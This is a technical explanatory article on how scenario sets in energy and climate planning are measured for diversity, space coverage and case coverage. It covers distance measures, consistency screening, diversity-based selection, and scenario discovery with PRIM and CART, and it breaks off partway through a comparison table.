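# Measuring the Diversity and Coverage of Scenario Sets

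## Scenario sets and the three meanings of coverage

A scenario describes one possible future, in numbers, narrative or both, with no claim that it is likely. Planners in energy, climate policy, defence and business usually work with a scenario set, a small group of scenarios presented together. They hope that a plan that works in every scenario will also work in whatever future occurs. How reasonable that hope is depends on which futures the set includes. Energy and climate researchers have developed ways to measure how far apart the scenarios lie, how much of the range of possible futures they cover, and how the covered range compares with later events.

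The scenario method dates from the decades after the Second World War. Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte (2017), in *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research*, trace it to Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, who described the future in stories written as if by people living in it and called them scenarios. In France, Gaston Berger was developing scenarios of desirable futures to guide public policy. The oil company Shell adopted the technique in the 1960s to imagine surprises that would upset its strategy. There is still no single agreed definition, but most require a scenario to be plausible and internally consistent. The 2014 glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". The energy modellers' wiki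 openmod reproduces this wording.

### Thousands of model runs, a handful of scenarios

Most scenarios in climate research come from integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy, land use and climate to produce emissions scenarios. Modellers get a new scenario each time they change the assumptions about population, technology costs or policy, so the number of scenarios grows quickly. A large collection of scenarios or model runs is called an ensemble. *Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights* (Guivarch, Le Gallic and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual size at dozens to thousands, and mentions 414 scenarios in the database behind the IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C of warming.

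Climate researchers and governments used far smaller sets. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on the IPCC, counts four generations of these sets, treating the RCPs and SSPs together as the fourth.

| Series | Developed | Number of scenarios | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA90 | 1988–1990 | 4 | Inputs to climate models for the first IPCC assessment |
| IS92 | 1991–1994 | 6 | First global scenarios with estimates for the full suite of greenhouse gases |
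| SRES (Special Report on Emissions Scenarios) | 1996–2000 | 40, with 6 "markers" for general use | Four storylines on two axes: regional or global, economic or environmental |
| RCP (Representative Concentration Pathways) | 2005–2010 | 4 | Each leads to a specified radiative forcing, the human-caused change in the planet's energy balance |
| SSP (Shared Socioeconomic Pathways) | 2010–2016 | 5 | Storylines with figures for population and economic growth, before any climate policy |

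Modellers now combine an SSP storyline with a forcing level. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024) proposes seven scenarios for the next round of climate model runs, from "High" to "Very Low" emissions.

There are only seven scenarios, although the integrated assessment models could supply hundreds, partly because computing is limited. A full climate model takes a lot of work and computing time to set up and run, and its output takes a lot of storage, so each modelling group can run only a few scenarios. People's attention is also limited. Guivarch, Le Gallic and their co-authors mention information overload and "scenario fatigue" among people in planning workshops, and the difficulty of explaining a large ensemble to non-experts. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (Ter Horst, Steinmann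 and Kwakkel, 2026) cites the scenario planner Peter Schwartz's advice to use no more than three or four scenarios, each built around two or three uncertainties.

Reducing 414 scenarios to seven discards more than 98 per cent of them. In IPCC reports and similar assessments, experts have mostly chosen which scenarios to keep through discussion and consultation, which can work well but leaves outsiders little to check.

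### Why analysts look for spread

When a user can absorb only a few scenarios, scenario analysts mostly prefer a set that differs widely over one built around the most likely scenario, perhaps with a high and a low variant. They do so because of deep uncertainty, a situation in which people cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. Any of these disagreements is enough to undermine a best estimate. If people dispute the probabilities, they cannot agree on which scenario is most likely. If experts dispute the model, a probability computed with it holds only for those who accept the model. If people value outcomes differently, they also disagree about which errors would be serious, so a central case that seems sensible to one group can seem reckless to another. A planner facing deep uncertainty can still ask whether a policy would work under very different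 conditions, and she needs widely differing scenarios to test this.

The IPCC's IS92 scenarios show how a "central" scenario can mislead. Researchers often used one of the six, IS92a, as their baseline, although its makers had recommended using the full range. In the SRES report, the IPCC found that IS92a was central for global population growth, economic development and carbon dioxide emissions, but not for some of its regional assumptions. No scenario can be central on every characteristic that some user cares about. According to lecture slides by Marbaix (2013), one criterion for choosing the later RCPs was an even number of scenarios, so that no middle one would look like a best estimate.

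This approach still relies on judgements of likelihood to set the limits of the range. Van Vuuren and his co-authors attach no probabilities to their seven scenarios, but they require each one to be plausible, meaning it has a non-negligible likelihood, and they want the top scenario to be "as high as plausible". They dropped SSP5-8.5, the top scenario in the previous range, because they judged it no longer plausible given falling renewable costs, new climate policies and recent emission trends. They call plausibility a subjective judgement and accept that the real future may lie outside their range. Every measure of coverage depends on a similar judgement, because someone has to decide where the range of possible futures ends.

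### A space with two variables

Suppose an analyst describes the world's energy system in 2050 with two variables. She lets energy demand range from 400 to 800 exajoules a year, and the low-carbon share of supply from 20 to 100 per cent. (The figures are invented.) To make the variables comparable, she rescales each so that 0 is the lowest value she allows and 1 is the highest. Each future is then a point $(d, s)$ in a square with sides of length 1, where $d$ is rescaled demand and $s$ is the rescaled low-carbon share. The square is her variable space, the set of all combinations of values of the variables chosen to describe the futures.

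Her model is one line of arithmetic. Fossil energy use is demand times the share that is not low-carbon, which in the rescaled variables comes to

$$F = 320\,(1 + d)(1 - s) \text{ exajoules.}$$

The square holds the model's assumptions, so it is the input space. The possible results, from 0 to 640 exajoules of fossil energy, form the output space.

In the future at $(0, 0)$, demand is 400 exajoules and 20 per cent of supply is low-carbon. In the future at $(1, 0.5)$, demand is 800 exajoules and 60 per cent of supply is low-carbon. The two points are far apart in the square, but fossil energy use is 320 exajoules in both. *A guide to Representative Concentration Pathways*, from the Oslo climate research institute CICERO, makes the same point about real scenarios, where a larger renewable share can offset higher energy consumption and leave the radiative forcing unchanged.

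A claim that a scenario set is diverse is incomplete unless the space in which diversity is measured is specified. The RCPs differ in forcing, which is an output of integrated assessment models, and very different societies could produce any one of them. The SSPs differ in inputs to those models, such as population and economic growth. Whether a quantity is an input or an output depends on the model, since emissions are an output of an integrated assessment model but an input to a climate model.

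### Diverse, representative, or neither

Diversity is how far apart the scenarios in a set lie under a stated distance measure. Four scenarios at the corners of the square are very diverse under ordinary straight-line distance, because even the closest pairs are a full side-length apart. But the set contains nothing like a future with medium demand and a medium low-carbon share, which lies at $(0.5, 0.5)$, 0.71 from all four scenarios. Sets of roughly this shape are common, because a popular technique called Intuitive Logics crosses the high and low values of the most important drivers, as Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024) describe in *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*.

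If the four scenarios are moved inward to the points where each coordinate is either 0.25 or 0.75, the closest pairs are only 0.5 apart, so the set is half as diverse by this measure. But coverage improves. The coverage radius, which is the largest distance from any point of the variable space to its nearest scenario, falls from 0.71 for the corner set to 0.35.

Adding scenarios does not remove the tension. A fifth scenario in the centre of the corner set cuts the coverage radius from 0.71 to 0.5, but it also reduces the distance between the closest pair from 1 to 0.71. Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024) encountered this trade-off in real sets. In *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, they found that the six major global sets they examined scored relatively well on diversity, but they also ask when a further scenario covers new ground and when it merely adds redundancy.

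Representativeness is how well the set reflects the ensemble it was chosen from. Suppose the analyst has 1,000 model runs, with 900 clustered around the middle of the square and 100 in the corner where demand is high and the low-carbon share is low. If she divides the runs into three equal groups and takes a typical member of each, all three scenarios will come from the middle. They represent the ensemble fairly but omit the corner with the highest fossil energy use. A method that selects scenarios for their distance from one another would readily include the corner, but it would just as readily include a single freak run. Guivarch and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper that diversity techniques can give prominence to outliers.

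They also stress that even a large ensemble does not explore the possibilities fully or equally. Nine hundred runs in the middle may show only that modellers like to run such cases. The word "representative" in the RCPs' name has a similar limit. According to the IPCC's *Towards New Scenarios for Analysis of Emissions*, the report of a 2007 expert meeting, the request was for pathways compatible with the full range of emissions scenarios in the scientific literature. The RCPs therefore represent what researchers had published, and they represent its range more than its typical cases.

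### Coverage of what?

Steinmann and colleagues list comprehensiveness as a criterion separate from diversity and plausibility. They say a set should describe the possible developments as completely as it can, so that users have no blind spots. This is usually called "coverage", but the literature uses that word for at least three different quantities. Each compares a set with something else, and most of the confusion arises because writers don't state what the set is being compared with.

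**Space coverage** is how much of a chosen variable space lies inside or near a scenario set. These two criteria can rank sets in opposite orders. The four corner scenarios enclose the whole square, while the four inner ones enclose a quarter of it. But if a future counts as covered when a scenario lies within 0.36 of it, the inner set covers the whole square and the corner set about 41 per cent. Space coverage also depends on the range chosen for each variable. If the analyst decides that demand could reach 1,200 exajoules, the same corner set, whose highest demand is 800, encloses only half of the enlarged space.

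**Case coverage** comes from scenario discovery, in which analysts run a policy through many modelled futures and describe the region in which it fails. (The "scenario" here is a region of the input space, where so far it was a single point.) Case coverage is the share of all cases of interest that the described region captures. With $X_I$ for the cases of interest, usually the failures, and $R_1, \dots, R_n$ for the regions, the definition that ter Horst and colleagues give amounts to

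$$\text{case coverage} = \frac{|X_I \cap (R_1 \cup \dots \cup R_n)|}{|X_I|}.$$

Its companion is density, the share of the cases inside the region that are of interest.

Suppose the policy in the energy example fails when fossil energy use exceeds 320 exajoules. Of 1,000 runs spread evenly over the square, about 307 fail. The region "$d$ above 0.5 and $s$ below 0.3" contains 150 runs, all of which fail, so density is 100 per cent. But the other 157 failures lie outside the region, so case coverage is only 49 per cent. Loosening the limits to "$d$ above 0.25 and $s$ below 0.4" expands the region to 300 runs, of which 262 fail. Case coverage rises to 85 per cent and density falls to 87 per cent. An analyst who wants to warn a minister about the policy's weak point might be content with this region, even though it covers only 30 per cent of the square and leaves the rest undescribed, because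 her purpose doesn't require high space coverage.

**Outcome coverage** is whether, or how often, what later happened fell inside the range of a scenario set. It is the only one of these quantities that can be measured only after the fact. A forecaster's 90 per cent intervals should miss about one time in ten, and anyone can check whether they do. A scenario range without probabilities implies no such rate, which makes its outcome coverage harder to interpret. A single miss does not refute the range, and a hit may mean only that the range was very wide.

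High space coverage does not guarantee a hit. If demand in 2050 turns out to be 900 exajoules, it falls outside the range of the corner set, which enclosed 100 per cent of the original square. A set that encloses no area can still score hits. Suppose three scenarios lie on a diagonal line, at $(0.1, 0.9)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.9, 0.1)$, so that demand goes up whenever the low-carbon share goes down. If the world ends up at $(0.85, 0.85)$, checking one variable at a time gives two hits, since both values lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Yet none of the three scenarios described a future in which high demand is met almost entirely from low-carbon sources.

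## Measuring how different the scenarios in a set are

Every measure of diversity starts from the distance between two scenarios. With $u_{ji}$ for the value of scenario $j$ on variable $i$, and $N$ variables in all, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between scenarios $j$ and $k$ is

$$D(u_j,u_k) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (u_{ji}-u_{ki})^2}.$$

A set of $M$ scenarios contains $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, which makes three pairs for three scenarios and six for four. To get one number for the whole set $S$, an analyst can add up the distances, take their mean, or take the smallest:

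$$T(S) = \sum_{j<k} D(u_j,u_k), \qquad \bar{D}(S) = \frac{2\,T(S)}{M(M-1)}, \qquad D_{\min}(S) = \min_{j<k} D(u_j,u_k).$$

On all three, a larger value means more diversity. With $X$ for the variable space, the coverage radius is

$$R(S) = \max_{x \in X}\, \min_{j} D(x,u_j),$$

and a smaller value means better coverage.

### Five sets on a line

A single variable running from 0 to 1 is enough to show how these measures disagree.

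| Set | Total distance | Smallest distance | Coverage radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 0.5, 1} | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| {0, 0.05, 1} | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| {1/6, 1/2, 5/6} | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| {0, 1/3, 2/3, 1} | 3.33 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| {0, 0.05, 0.95, 1} | 3.90 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The first two sets have the same total, although the second contains two nearly identical scenarios. With three scenarios on a line, the total is always twice the distance between the outer two, so the position of the middle one makes no difference. With four, the total is three times the distance between the outer two plus the distance between the inner two. The set {0, 0.05, 0.95, 1} therefore has a higher total than the evenly spaced set, and an analyst who maximises the total will push the inner scenarios towards the ends. The highest possible total, 4, belongs to {0, 0, 1, 1}, which contains only two distinct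 scenarios. The mean is the total divided by the number of pairs, so it ranks sets of equal size the same way and has the same defect.

Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki (2025), in *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*, measure a set's diversity by the smallest distance between any two scenarios, so that maximising diversity never makes two scenarios too similar. However, this measure ignores every pair but the closest. The sets {0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9} and {0, 0.3, 0.7, 1} both score 0.3, although the second spans more of the line. A compromise is the harmonic mean, the number of pairs divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their distances. It takes every pair into account but drops sharply if any one distance is short. For example, {0, 0.5, 1} scores 0.60, while {0, 0.05, 1} scores only 0.14. Tietje (2005), in *Identification of a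 small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios*, used this mean to select scenarios.

The set {1/6, 1/2, 5/6} has the smallest coverage radius that three scenarios can achieve, because each scenario sits in the middle of its own third of the line. But the smallest distance between two of its scenarios is 0.33, compared with 0.50 for {0, 0.5, 1}. As with the corner and inner sets in the square, the most diverse set is not the one with the best coverage. An analyst who wants to test a plan against extreme conditions would choose {0, 0.5, 1}. She would move the scenarios inward if she wanted every possible outcome to be close to one of them. To include both extremes and still have a radius of 1/6, she would need a fourth scenario.

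With more variables, she can find the radius by assigning every point of the space to its nearest scenario, which divides the space into regions called Voronoi cells. The radius is the largest distance from a scenario to a point in its cell. In {0, 0.05, 1}, for instance, the last scenario's cell runs from 0.525 to 1, so its farthest point is 0.475 from the scenario, which is the radius.

### Units, weights and correlated variables

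Distances are meaningful only when the variables share a scale. In the energy example, the squared distance between opposite corners of the square is $400^2 + 80^2$ in raw units, and the low-carbon share contributes only 4 per cent of it. If the analyst recorded demand in thousands of exajoules instead, demand would contribute almost nothing.

Her rescaling removes the dependence on units, but makes distance depend on each variable's range. If she raises the upper limit for demand to 1,200 exajoules, a difference of 400 exajoules shrinks from 1 to 0.5, and its contribution to the squared distance falls to a quarter. Widening a variable's range therefore gives each unit of it less weight. Aalto and colleagues base their scale on probability, setting the expected outcome at 0 and placing −2 and 2 so that outcomes beyond them have a combined probability of about 5 per cent. They use the scale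 even for variables without a natural unit, such as the tightness of regulation.

An analyst can also state weights openly, by giving each variable a weight $w_i$:

$$D_w(u_j,u_k) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(u_{ji}-u_{ki})^2}.$$

Leaving the weights out amounts to setting them all to 1, which is also a choice. It can mislead when two variables measure nearly the same thing. If an analyst includes both total energy demand and electricity demand, a difference in economic growth may show up in both and count twice. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the correlation matrix $\Sigma$. For variables with a standard deviation of 1, it is

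$$D_M(u,v) = \sqrt{(u-v)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(u-v)}.$$

If two variables have a correlation of 0.4, two scenarios that differ by one standard deviation on each variable have a straight-line distance of 1.41. Their Mahalanobis distance is 1.20 if one scenario is higher on both variables, as the correlation would lead us to expect, and 1.83 if it is higher on one and lower on the other.

An analyst who looks for large Mahalanobis distances will favour scenarios that go against the correlation, but those combinations are also less likely. Aalto and colleagues use the measure for the opposite purpose, treating a scenario's large Mahalanobis distance from the expected future as a sign of implausibility.

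### Levels that are not numbers

Many scenario factors have no numerical scale. In November 2013, 30 people from governments, NGOs, universities, companies and the media in Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam met in Ha Long to build scenarios of food and climate. In *Multi-factor, multi-state, multi-model scenarios*, Mason-D'Croz, Vervoort and colleagues (2016) describe the four scenarios the group settled on. The numbers in the table are the original labels of the participants' factor levels.

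| Scenario | Agricultural investment | Enforcement and regional collaboration | Land degradation | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land of the Golden Mekong | 1: high, public and private | 1: strong | 1: low | 1: common and regulated |
| Buffalo, Buffalo | 2: high, private only | 2: weak | 2: high | 2: unregulated |
| The Doreki Dragon | 2: high, private only | 1: strong | 2: high | 1: common and regulated |
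| Tigers on a Train | 3: low, public and private | 1: strong | 1: low | 3: protectionist and closed |

The simplest distance for such data is the number of factors on which two scenarios differ:

$$D_H(u_j,u_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} [\,u_{ji} \neq u_{ki}\,],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the levels differ and 0 if they are the same. Golden Mekong and Buffalo, Buffalo differ on all four factors, so they are 4 apart. Golden Mekong and Tigers on a Train share two levels and are 2 apart.

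Treating the labels as quantities gives a different result. The straight-line distance from Golden Mekong, (1, 1, 1, 1), is 2 to Buffalo, Buffalo, (2, 2, 2, 2), and 2.83 to Tigers on a Train, (3, 1, 1, 3). Golden Mekong now looks closer to Buffalo, Buffalo, which differs from it on every factor, than to Tigers on a Train, which matches it on half of them, only because closed markets happen to be number 3 on the list. In *A Structured Method for Identifying and Visualizing Scenarios*, Seeve (2018) criticises several published selection methods for calculating with such labels, and credits Tietje with checking only whether two levels differ.

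Counting differences loses information when the levels have an order. A change from low to high land degradation should perhaps be treated as a bigger difference than a change from low to medium, but each adds the same amount to the count. An analyst can keep the order for some factors and ignore it for others, as long as she says which.

Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, refine the count by giving rare levels more weight. Let $z_{jm}$ be 1 if scenario $j$ contains level $m$ and 0 if not, let $p_m$ be the share of all candidate scenarios that contain the level, and let $J$ be the number of factors. Their chi-squared distance is

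$$d(j,k) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{m} \frac{1}{p_m}\,(z_{jm}-z_{km})^2}.$$

A level that only one of the two scenarios contains adds 2 to the sum if half the candidates contain it, and 10 if a tenth do. The weighting helps a user spot unusual candidates, but it makes the distance between two scenarios depend on which other candidates are in the pool.

### Removing combinations that contradict themselves

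Ten factors with four levels each give 1,048,576 combinations. Many of them make no sense, and an analyst who selected only for difference could easily end up with those. Most selection methods therefore begin with a consistency check. Experts can't review a million combinations, so they judge the consistency of pairs of levels, and the analyst calculates a score for each combination from its pairs.

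The methods differ in how they treat pairs of factor levels that fit poorly together. In Tietje's procedures, the analyst adds or multiplies the pair scores and keeps the combinations that score well. According to Seeve, Tietje's measure of consistency can exclude a combination because of a single contradictory pair. The method in *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) starts from a compatibility table. The Ha Long participants filled one in for their four factors, marking each pair of levels 0 for impossible, 1 for uncertain or disputed and 2 for possible. They deliberately did not rate likelihood. Their factors allowed 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations, of which 21 remained after screening.

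Seeve and Vilkkumaa let consistent pairs of levels offset inconsistent ones. Experts score each pair from −3 to 3, and a combination's consistency is the average score of its pairs. In an invented example about a Finnish electricity retailer, one combination has competitors arriving from other industries, few customers switching supplier, and slow digitalisation. The arrival of competitors scores −3 with each of the other two levels, which score 3 with each other, so the average is −1. The analyst then keeps a fixed number of the most consistent combinations, say 1,000 or 10,000.

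Seeve and Vilkkumaa prefer averaging because an interesting future may contain one odd pair. Their worry is reasonable because experts judge consistency by what they have seen. Aalto and colleagues give a historical example, though they use it to warn about correlations. Before 1970, Keynesian economists assumed that inflation and unemployment moved in opposite directions, but the first oil shock brought high levels of both. A consistency table from the 1960s might well have marked that combination as a contradiction, and a strict filter would then have deleted it before anyone measured diversity.

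### Choosing a few of those that remain

After removing the contradictory combinations, the analyst needs a rule for choosing a few of those that remain. Tietje proposed three approaches: a simple optimisation, a distance indicator for whole sets, and a small selection algorithm. All three are meant to find scenarios that are consistent and very different from one another. He tried them on a large scenario study from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, and the scenarios they selected were similar enough that he took the result as support for all three.

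In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016) describe Scenario Diversity Analysis, which they designed to correct two faults in existing scenario sets. Some sets are conservative, with every scenario close to business as usual, and others are unbalanced, with a few extreme scenarios among cautious ones. The analyst lists the variables and their possible states, rules out infeasible combinations, and looks for the set whose scenarios differ most. Carlsen and colleagues applied the method to the storylines behind the IPCC's emissions scenarios and found that they were not maximally diverse.

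Taken alone, that finding is a mild criticism. Few sets that people compose by discussion will match a computed maximum, so the size of the shortfall matters more than its existence. The finding is also compatible with the more favourable result that Carlsen and colleagues got from the same kind of analysis in 2024, since a set can miss the maximum and still be well spread.

Lord and his co-authors turned their method into a software tool called OLDFAR. It searches for several sets at once and maximises the differences both within and between them, so that users have real alternatives to choose from. Seeve objects that the distances depend on numbers assigned to the levels. Lord and colleagues describe their optimisation as robust to uncertainty about how people frame the factors and states. Mason-D'Croz and colleagues note that it compares scenarios in groups of three and four as well as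 in pairs.

At Ha Long, the 21 surviving combinations allowed 5,985 different sets of four, too many to compare by hand. The organisers used OLDFAR to select six diverse scenarios, and the participants voted for four of these. The vote could have reduced the diversity, because a diverse set of six can contain four scenarios that are much alike, but it did little harm here. The number of factors on which each pair differs adds up to 17 over the six pairs, and no four combinations of these levels could total more than 18, even without the compatibility check. The total is one short of 18 because enforcement is weak in only one of the four scenarios.

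The four Ha Long scenarios also include every level of every factor at least once. Seeve and Vilkkumaa explicitly require this, because maximising distance can lose levels that the participants considered relevant. The reason is the same as on the line. Suppose four scenarios share a factor with levels numbered 1, 2 and 3. The numerical differences between pairs add up to 8 for the assignment 1, 1, 3, 3 and only 7 for 1, 2, 3, 3, so maximising the sum drops the middle level. Counting the pairs that differ gives 4 for the first assignment and 5 for the second, which favours keeping the middle level, although a consistency filter can still exclude it.

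Under Seeve and Vilkkumaa's own rule, the analyst looks among the most consistent combinations for the smallest set that contains every level. If several sets of that size exist, she chooses the one whose least consistent member scores highest. The full electricity retailer example has six factors and 1,728 combinations, but Seeve and Vilkkumaa illustrate the rule with three factors, which have four, three and three levels. Covering every level takes at least four scenarios, because each scenario contains only one level of each factor. The chosen set has four combinations that each score 2.33 for consistency. The analyst rejects another set with a higher average, 2.42, because its least consistent members score only 2.00. The chosen set also leaves out the most consistent combination, which has a perfect score of 3.00.

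The Finnish National Emergency Supply Organization, which keeps essential production and infrastructure running in a crisis, used the method in 2017 to prepare scenarios for 2030. Its project group chose ten factors with four levels each, and the consistency filter cut roughly a million combinations to 10,000. The group could have used the covering rule to choose a set of four scenarios. But the organisation wanted five, including some with levels that were not necessarily in the most consistent combinations, so the group picked them by hand from a map of the 10,000.

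The map placed similar combinations close together, with similarity measured by chi-squared distance. Its two dimensions captured about 31 per cent of the variation among the combinations. Most of the difference between the third and fifth scenarios lay outside those dimensions, so the two looked more alike on the map than they were. Seeve and Vilkkumaa's tool reduces the risk of such misreadings by listing a combination's actual levels when the user clicks on it.

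### Selecting along principal components

Aalto and colleagues treat every uncertainty as a continuous, normally distributed variable instead of dividing it into levels, and ask experts for one correlation per pair of uncertainties. Ten uncertainties require 45 judgements, compared with 720 for a consistency table with four levels per factor, so analysts have less reason to drop a factor to save time. But they have to assume that relationships are roughly linear. If innovation is highest at medium levels of competition, for example, the correlation may be near zero even though the two are closely linked.

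There is no separate consistency filter in this method. Plausibility is part of the quantity that the analyst maximises:

$$P(S) = \alpha\,D_{\min}(S) - \max_{j}\, D_M(u_j)^2.$$

Here $D_M(u_j)$ is the Mahalanobis distance of scenario $j$ from the expected future, and $\alpha$ is the weight on diversity. The first term grows as the scenarios move apart, and the second penalises the least plausible scenario.

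The best scenarios lie along the principal components, the directions in which the assumed distribution varies most. Each component is a weighted combination of the original variables. The analyst places two scenarios on the first component, one on each side of the expected future. She adds a pair on the second component if its variance is at least a fraction $c$ of the first component's, and a pair on the third if it meets the same threshold, for a maximum of six scenarios.

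A team at the Finnish company Futures Platform demonstrated the method on the global market for electric cars in 2030. The team used eight uncertainties, including battery development, the price of electricity and concern about climate change. With $c = 2/3$, two components qualified and gave four scenarios; $c = 0.5$ would have given six. The team set $\alpha$ at 2.6 because it wanted scenarios close to the extremes. In the first scenario, substitutes for electric cars do very well (1.94 on the scale from −2 to 2), electricity is expensive (1.56) and consumers dislike electric cars (−1.87). In the second scenario, every sign is reversed.

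According to the published values, the two pairs of mirror-image scenarios are 7.8 and 7.2 apart, and the other four pairs are about 5.3 apart, so no two scenarios are close. Coverage is weaker. The set is balanced around the expected future, but that future is about 3.6 from the nearest scenario. All four scenarios also lie on a single plane in a space of eight dimensions, so a user of the set can't see how the uncertainties might vary in the other six directions.

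### What one weight can change

Whoever chooses the variables and their weights strongly influences which scenarios are rated most diverse. This is the main objection to measuring diversity at all, and a small example shows how serious it can be. Suppose the energy analyst has three candidate scenarios and can include only two.

| Candidate | Demand (exajoules) | Low-carbon share | Rescaled position |
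|---|---|---|---|
| A | 440 | 36% | (0.1, 0.2) |
| B | 760 | 52% | (0.9, 0.4) |
| C | 520 | 92% | (0.3, 0.9) |

With both weights at 1, the distances are 0.82 for A and B, 0.78 for B and C, and 0.73 for A and C. She presents A and B, the furthest apart. Then a colleague argues that the low-carbon share matters more to climate policy, so she doubles its weight. This reverses the ranking, with A and C now furthest apart at 1.01, followed by B and C at 0.93 and A and B at 0.85.

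The new weight changes the ranking and also removes B from the set, the only one of the three scenarios in which the policy from the earlier example fails. That policy fails when fossil energy use reaches 320 exajoules, and use is about 282 exajoules in A, 365 in B and 42 in C. An analyst who selected scenarios by policy failure would have kept B.

The best reply is that others can check stated weights. In this example, one line of algebra shows that all three distances are equal when the weight on the low-carbon share is 4/3. Below that value, A and B are the most distant pair, and above it, A and C are. The analyst can publish this threshold with her chosen weight, so that a critic knows exactly what to dispute. Experts who select scenarios by discussion also weight some differences more than others, but outsiders have no stated weights to change.

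The same check works for the balance between diversity and plausibility. In Aalto and colleagues' formula, the distance of the scenarios from the expected future is proportional to $\alpha$. With two uncertainties and a correlation of 0.4, the four scenarios are 0.7 standard deviations from the expected future when $\alpha$ is 1 and 2.1 when it is 3. The assumptions behind the scales and correlations can also be tested. Futures Platform has recorded them for 30 topics over a two-year horizon and planned to compare them with the outcomes in 2026.

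Changing the weights cannot correct for a factor that nobody included. The Ha Long participants wrote down nearly 150 factors, grouped them into 34, voted for the most relevant and the most uncertain, and cut the list to four before anyone measured a distance. Conflict received ten votes for uncertainty, second to markets with 20, but it was not one of the four and became a sub-factor to consider when writing the narratives. To find out how much that vote affected the final set, someone would have to add conflict as a fifth factor, fill in the extra rows of the compatibility table and run the selection again.

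## Choosing scenarios for diversity, for policy failure, or for both

Doubling one weight in the last example removed scenario B, the only candidate in which the policy failed. An analyst can keep such a scenario by using scenario discovery, which starts from the policy instead of from the distances between scenarios. Researchers at RAND developed this method in the early 2000s. Ter Horst and colleagues point out that it reverses the usual order, in which planners write scenarios first and then work out their consequences.

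### From a policy to a region of failures

The analyst works through four steps:

1. She fixes a policy, lists the model's uncertain inputs, gives each a range, and samples many combinations.
2. She runs the model for every combination and marks the failures, usually by setting a threshold on one output.
3. An algorithm searches the input space for a simple region that contains most of the failures and few other runs.
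4. If many failures remain outside the region, she looks for a second one. She may also repeat the exercise for another kind of failure.

Planners can use a rule that describes the region where a policy fails, such as "high demand and a small low-carbon share", to recognize when the policy is at risk, and writers can turn the rule into a narrative. In robust decision making, a broader method that includes scenario discovery, planners then revise the policy to perform better in that region and test the new version in the same way.

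The analyst judges a region by its case coverage, its density and how easily people can understand it. With $X$ for all runs, $X_I$ for the failures and $R$ for the region, the density defined earlier can be written as

$$\text{density} = \frac{|X_I \cap R|}{|X \cap R|}.$$

Analysts have no agreed measure of the third criterion, interpretability. They usually count the variables the rule restricts and the regions it needs.

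### Peeling a box

Most analysts carry out the third step with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999 as a way to find regions where some variable is unusually high. PRIM starts with a box around the whole input space. It compares thin slices at the top and bottom of each variable's range, removes the one whose removal leaves the highest density in the rest of the box, and repeats this with the smaller box. *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies for Survival Bump Hunting using Recursive Peeling Methods* (2015) explains the two settings that control the process: the share of the remaining runs in each slice, and the box size at which the peeling stops. Thin slices make the method "patient" because each cut removes only a few of the remaining runs. After peeling, PRIM tries pasting slices back on in case an earlier cut removed too much.

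The energy example had 1,000 runs spread evenly over the square, with 307 failures, so the density of the whole square is 31 per cent. Suppose each slice contains a tenth of the remaining runs. PRIM has four options for its first cut. Removing the lowest demand would raise the density to 33.6 per cent, and removing the highest demand would lower it to 28.7. Removing the lowest low-carbon shares would lower it to 23.6, and removing the highest would raise it to 34.1. PRIM therefore removes the highest low-carbon shares. Repeating this gives a series of boxes:

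| Slices removed | Lowest demand (rescaled) | Highest low-carbon share (rescaled) | Runs inside | Failures inside | Density | Case coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 307 | 31% | 100% |
| 6 | 0 | 0.53 | 531 | 307 | 58% | 100% |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 430 | 301 | 70% | 98% |
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 314 | 269 | 86% | 88% |
| 12 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 282 | 254 | 90% | 83% |

The first six slices remove no failures, because no run with a rescaled low-carbon share above 0.5 fails. After that, each gain in density means losing some failures. The boundary of the failures is a curve, so no box can reach 100 per cent on both measures, and the analyst has to decide where on the list to stop. She might stop at 11 slices if she is writing a warning, but would go further if she wants a rule that almost guarantees failure.

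Researchers have proposed many improvements to PRIM, but ter Horst and colleagues find that few have been widely adopted. The exception is a new scoring rule by Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, which works better with a mix of continuous, whole-number and categorical inputs and is now the default in the most widely used software.

### PRIM against decision trees

The main alternative is CART (Classification and Regression Trees). It splits the runs in two at the threshold that best separates failures from the rest, then splits each part again, and so on. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that CART often achieves better coverage and density than PRIM, but that studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

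Earlier comparisons of PRIM and CART used ad hoc test cases. Ter Horst and colleagues built a reusable library of eight shapes in which the true region of interest is known. They used two of the shapes to compare PRIM and CART with HHCART(D), a decision tree that can make slanted cuts across several variables. One shape was a rectangle rotated 45 degrees, and the other was a barbell, made of two circles joined by a bar. Each test had 10,000 points. The boundaries were blurred because real models rarely separate failure from success cleanly.

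| Shape | Algorithm | Regions | Case coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
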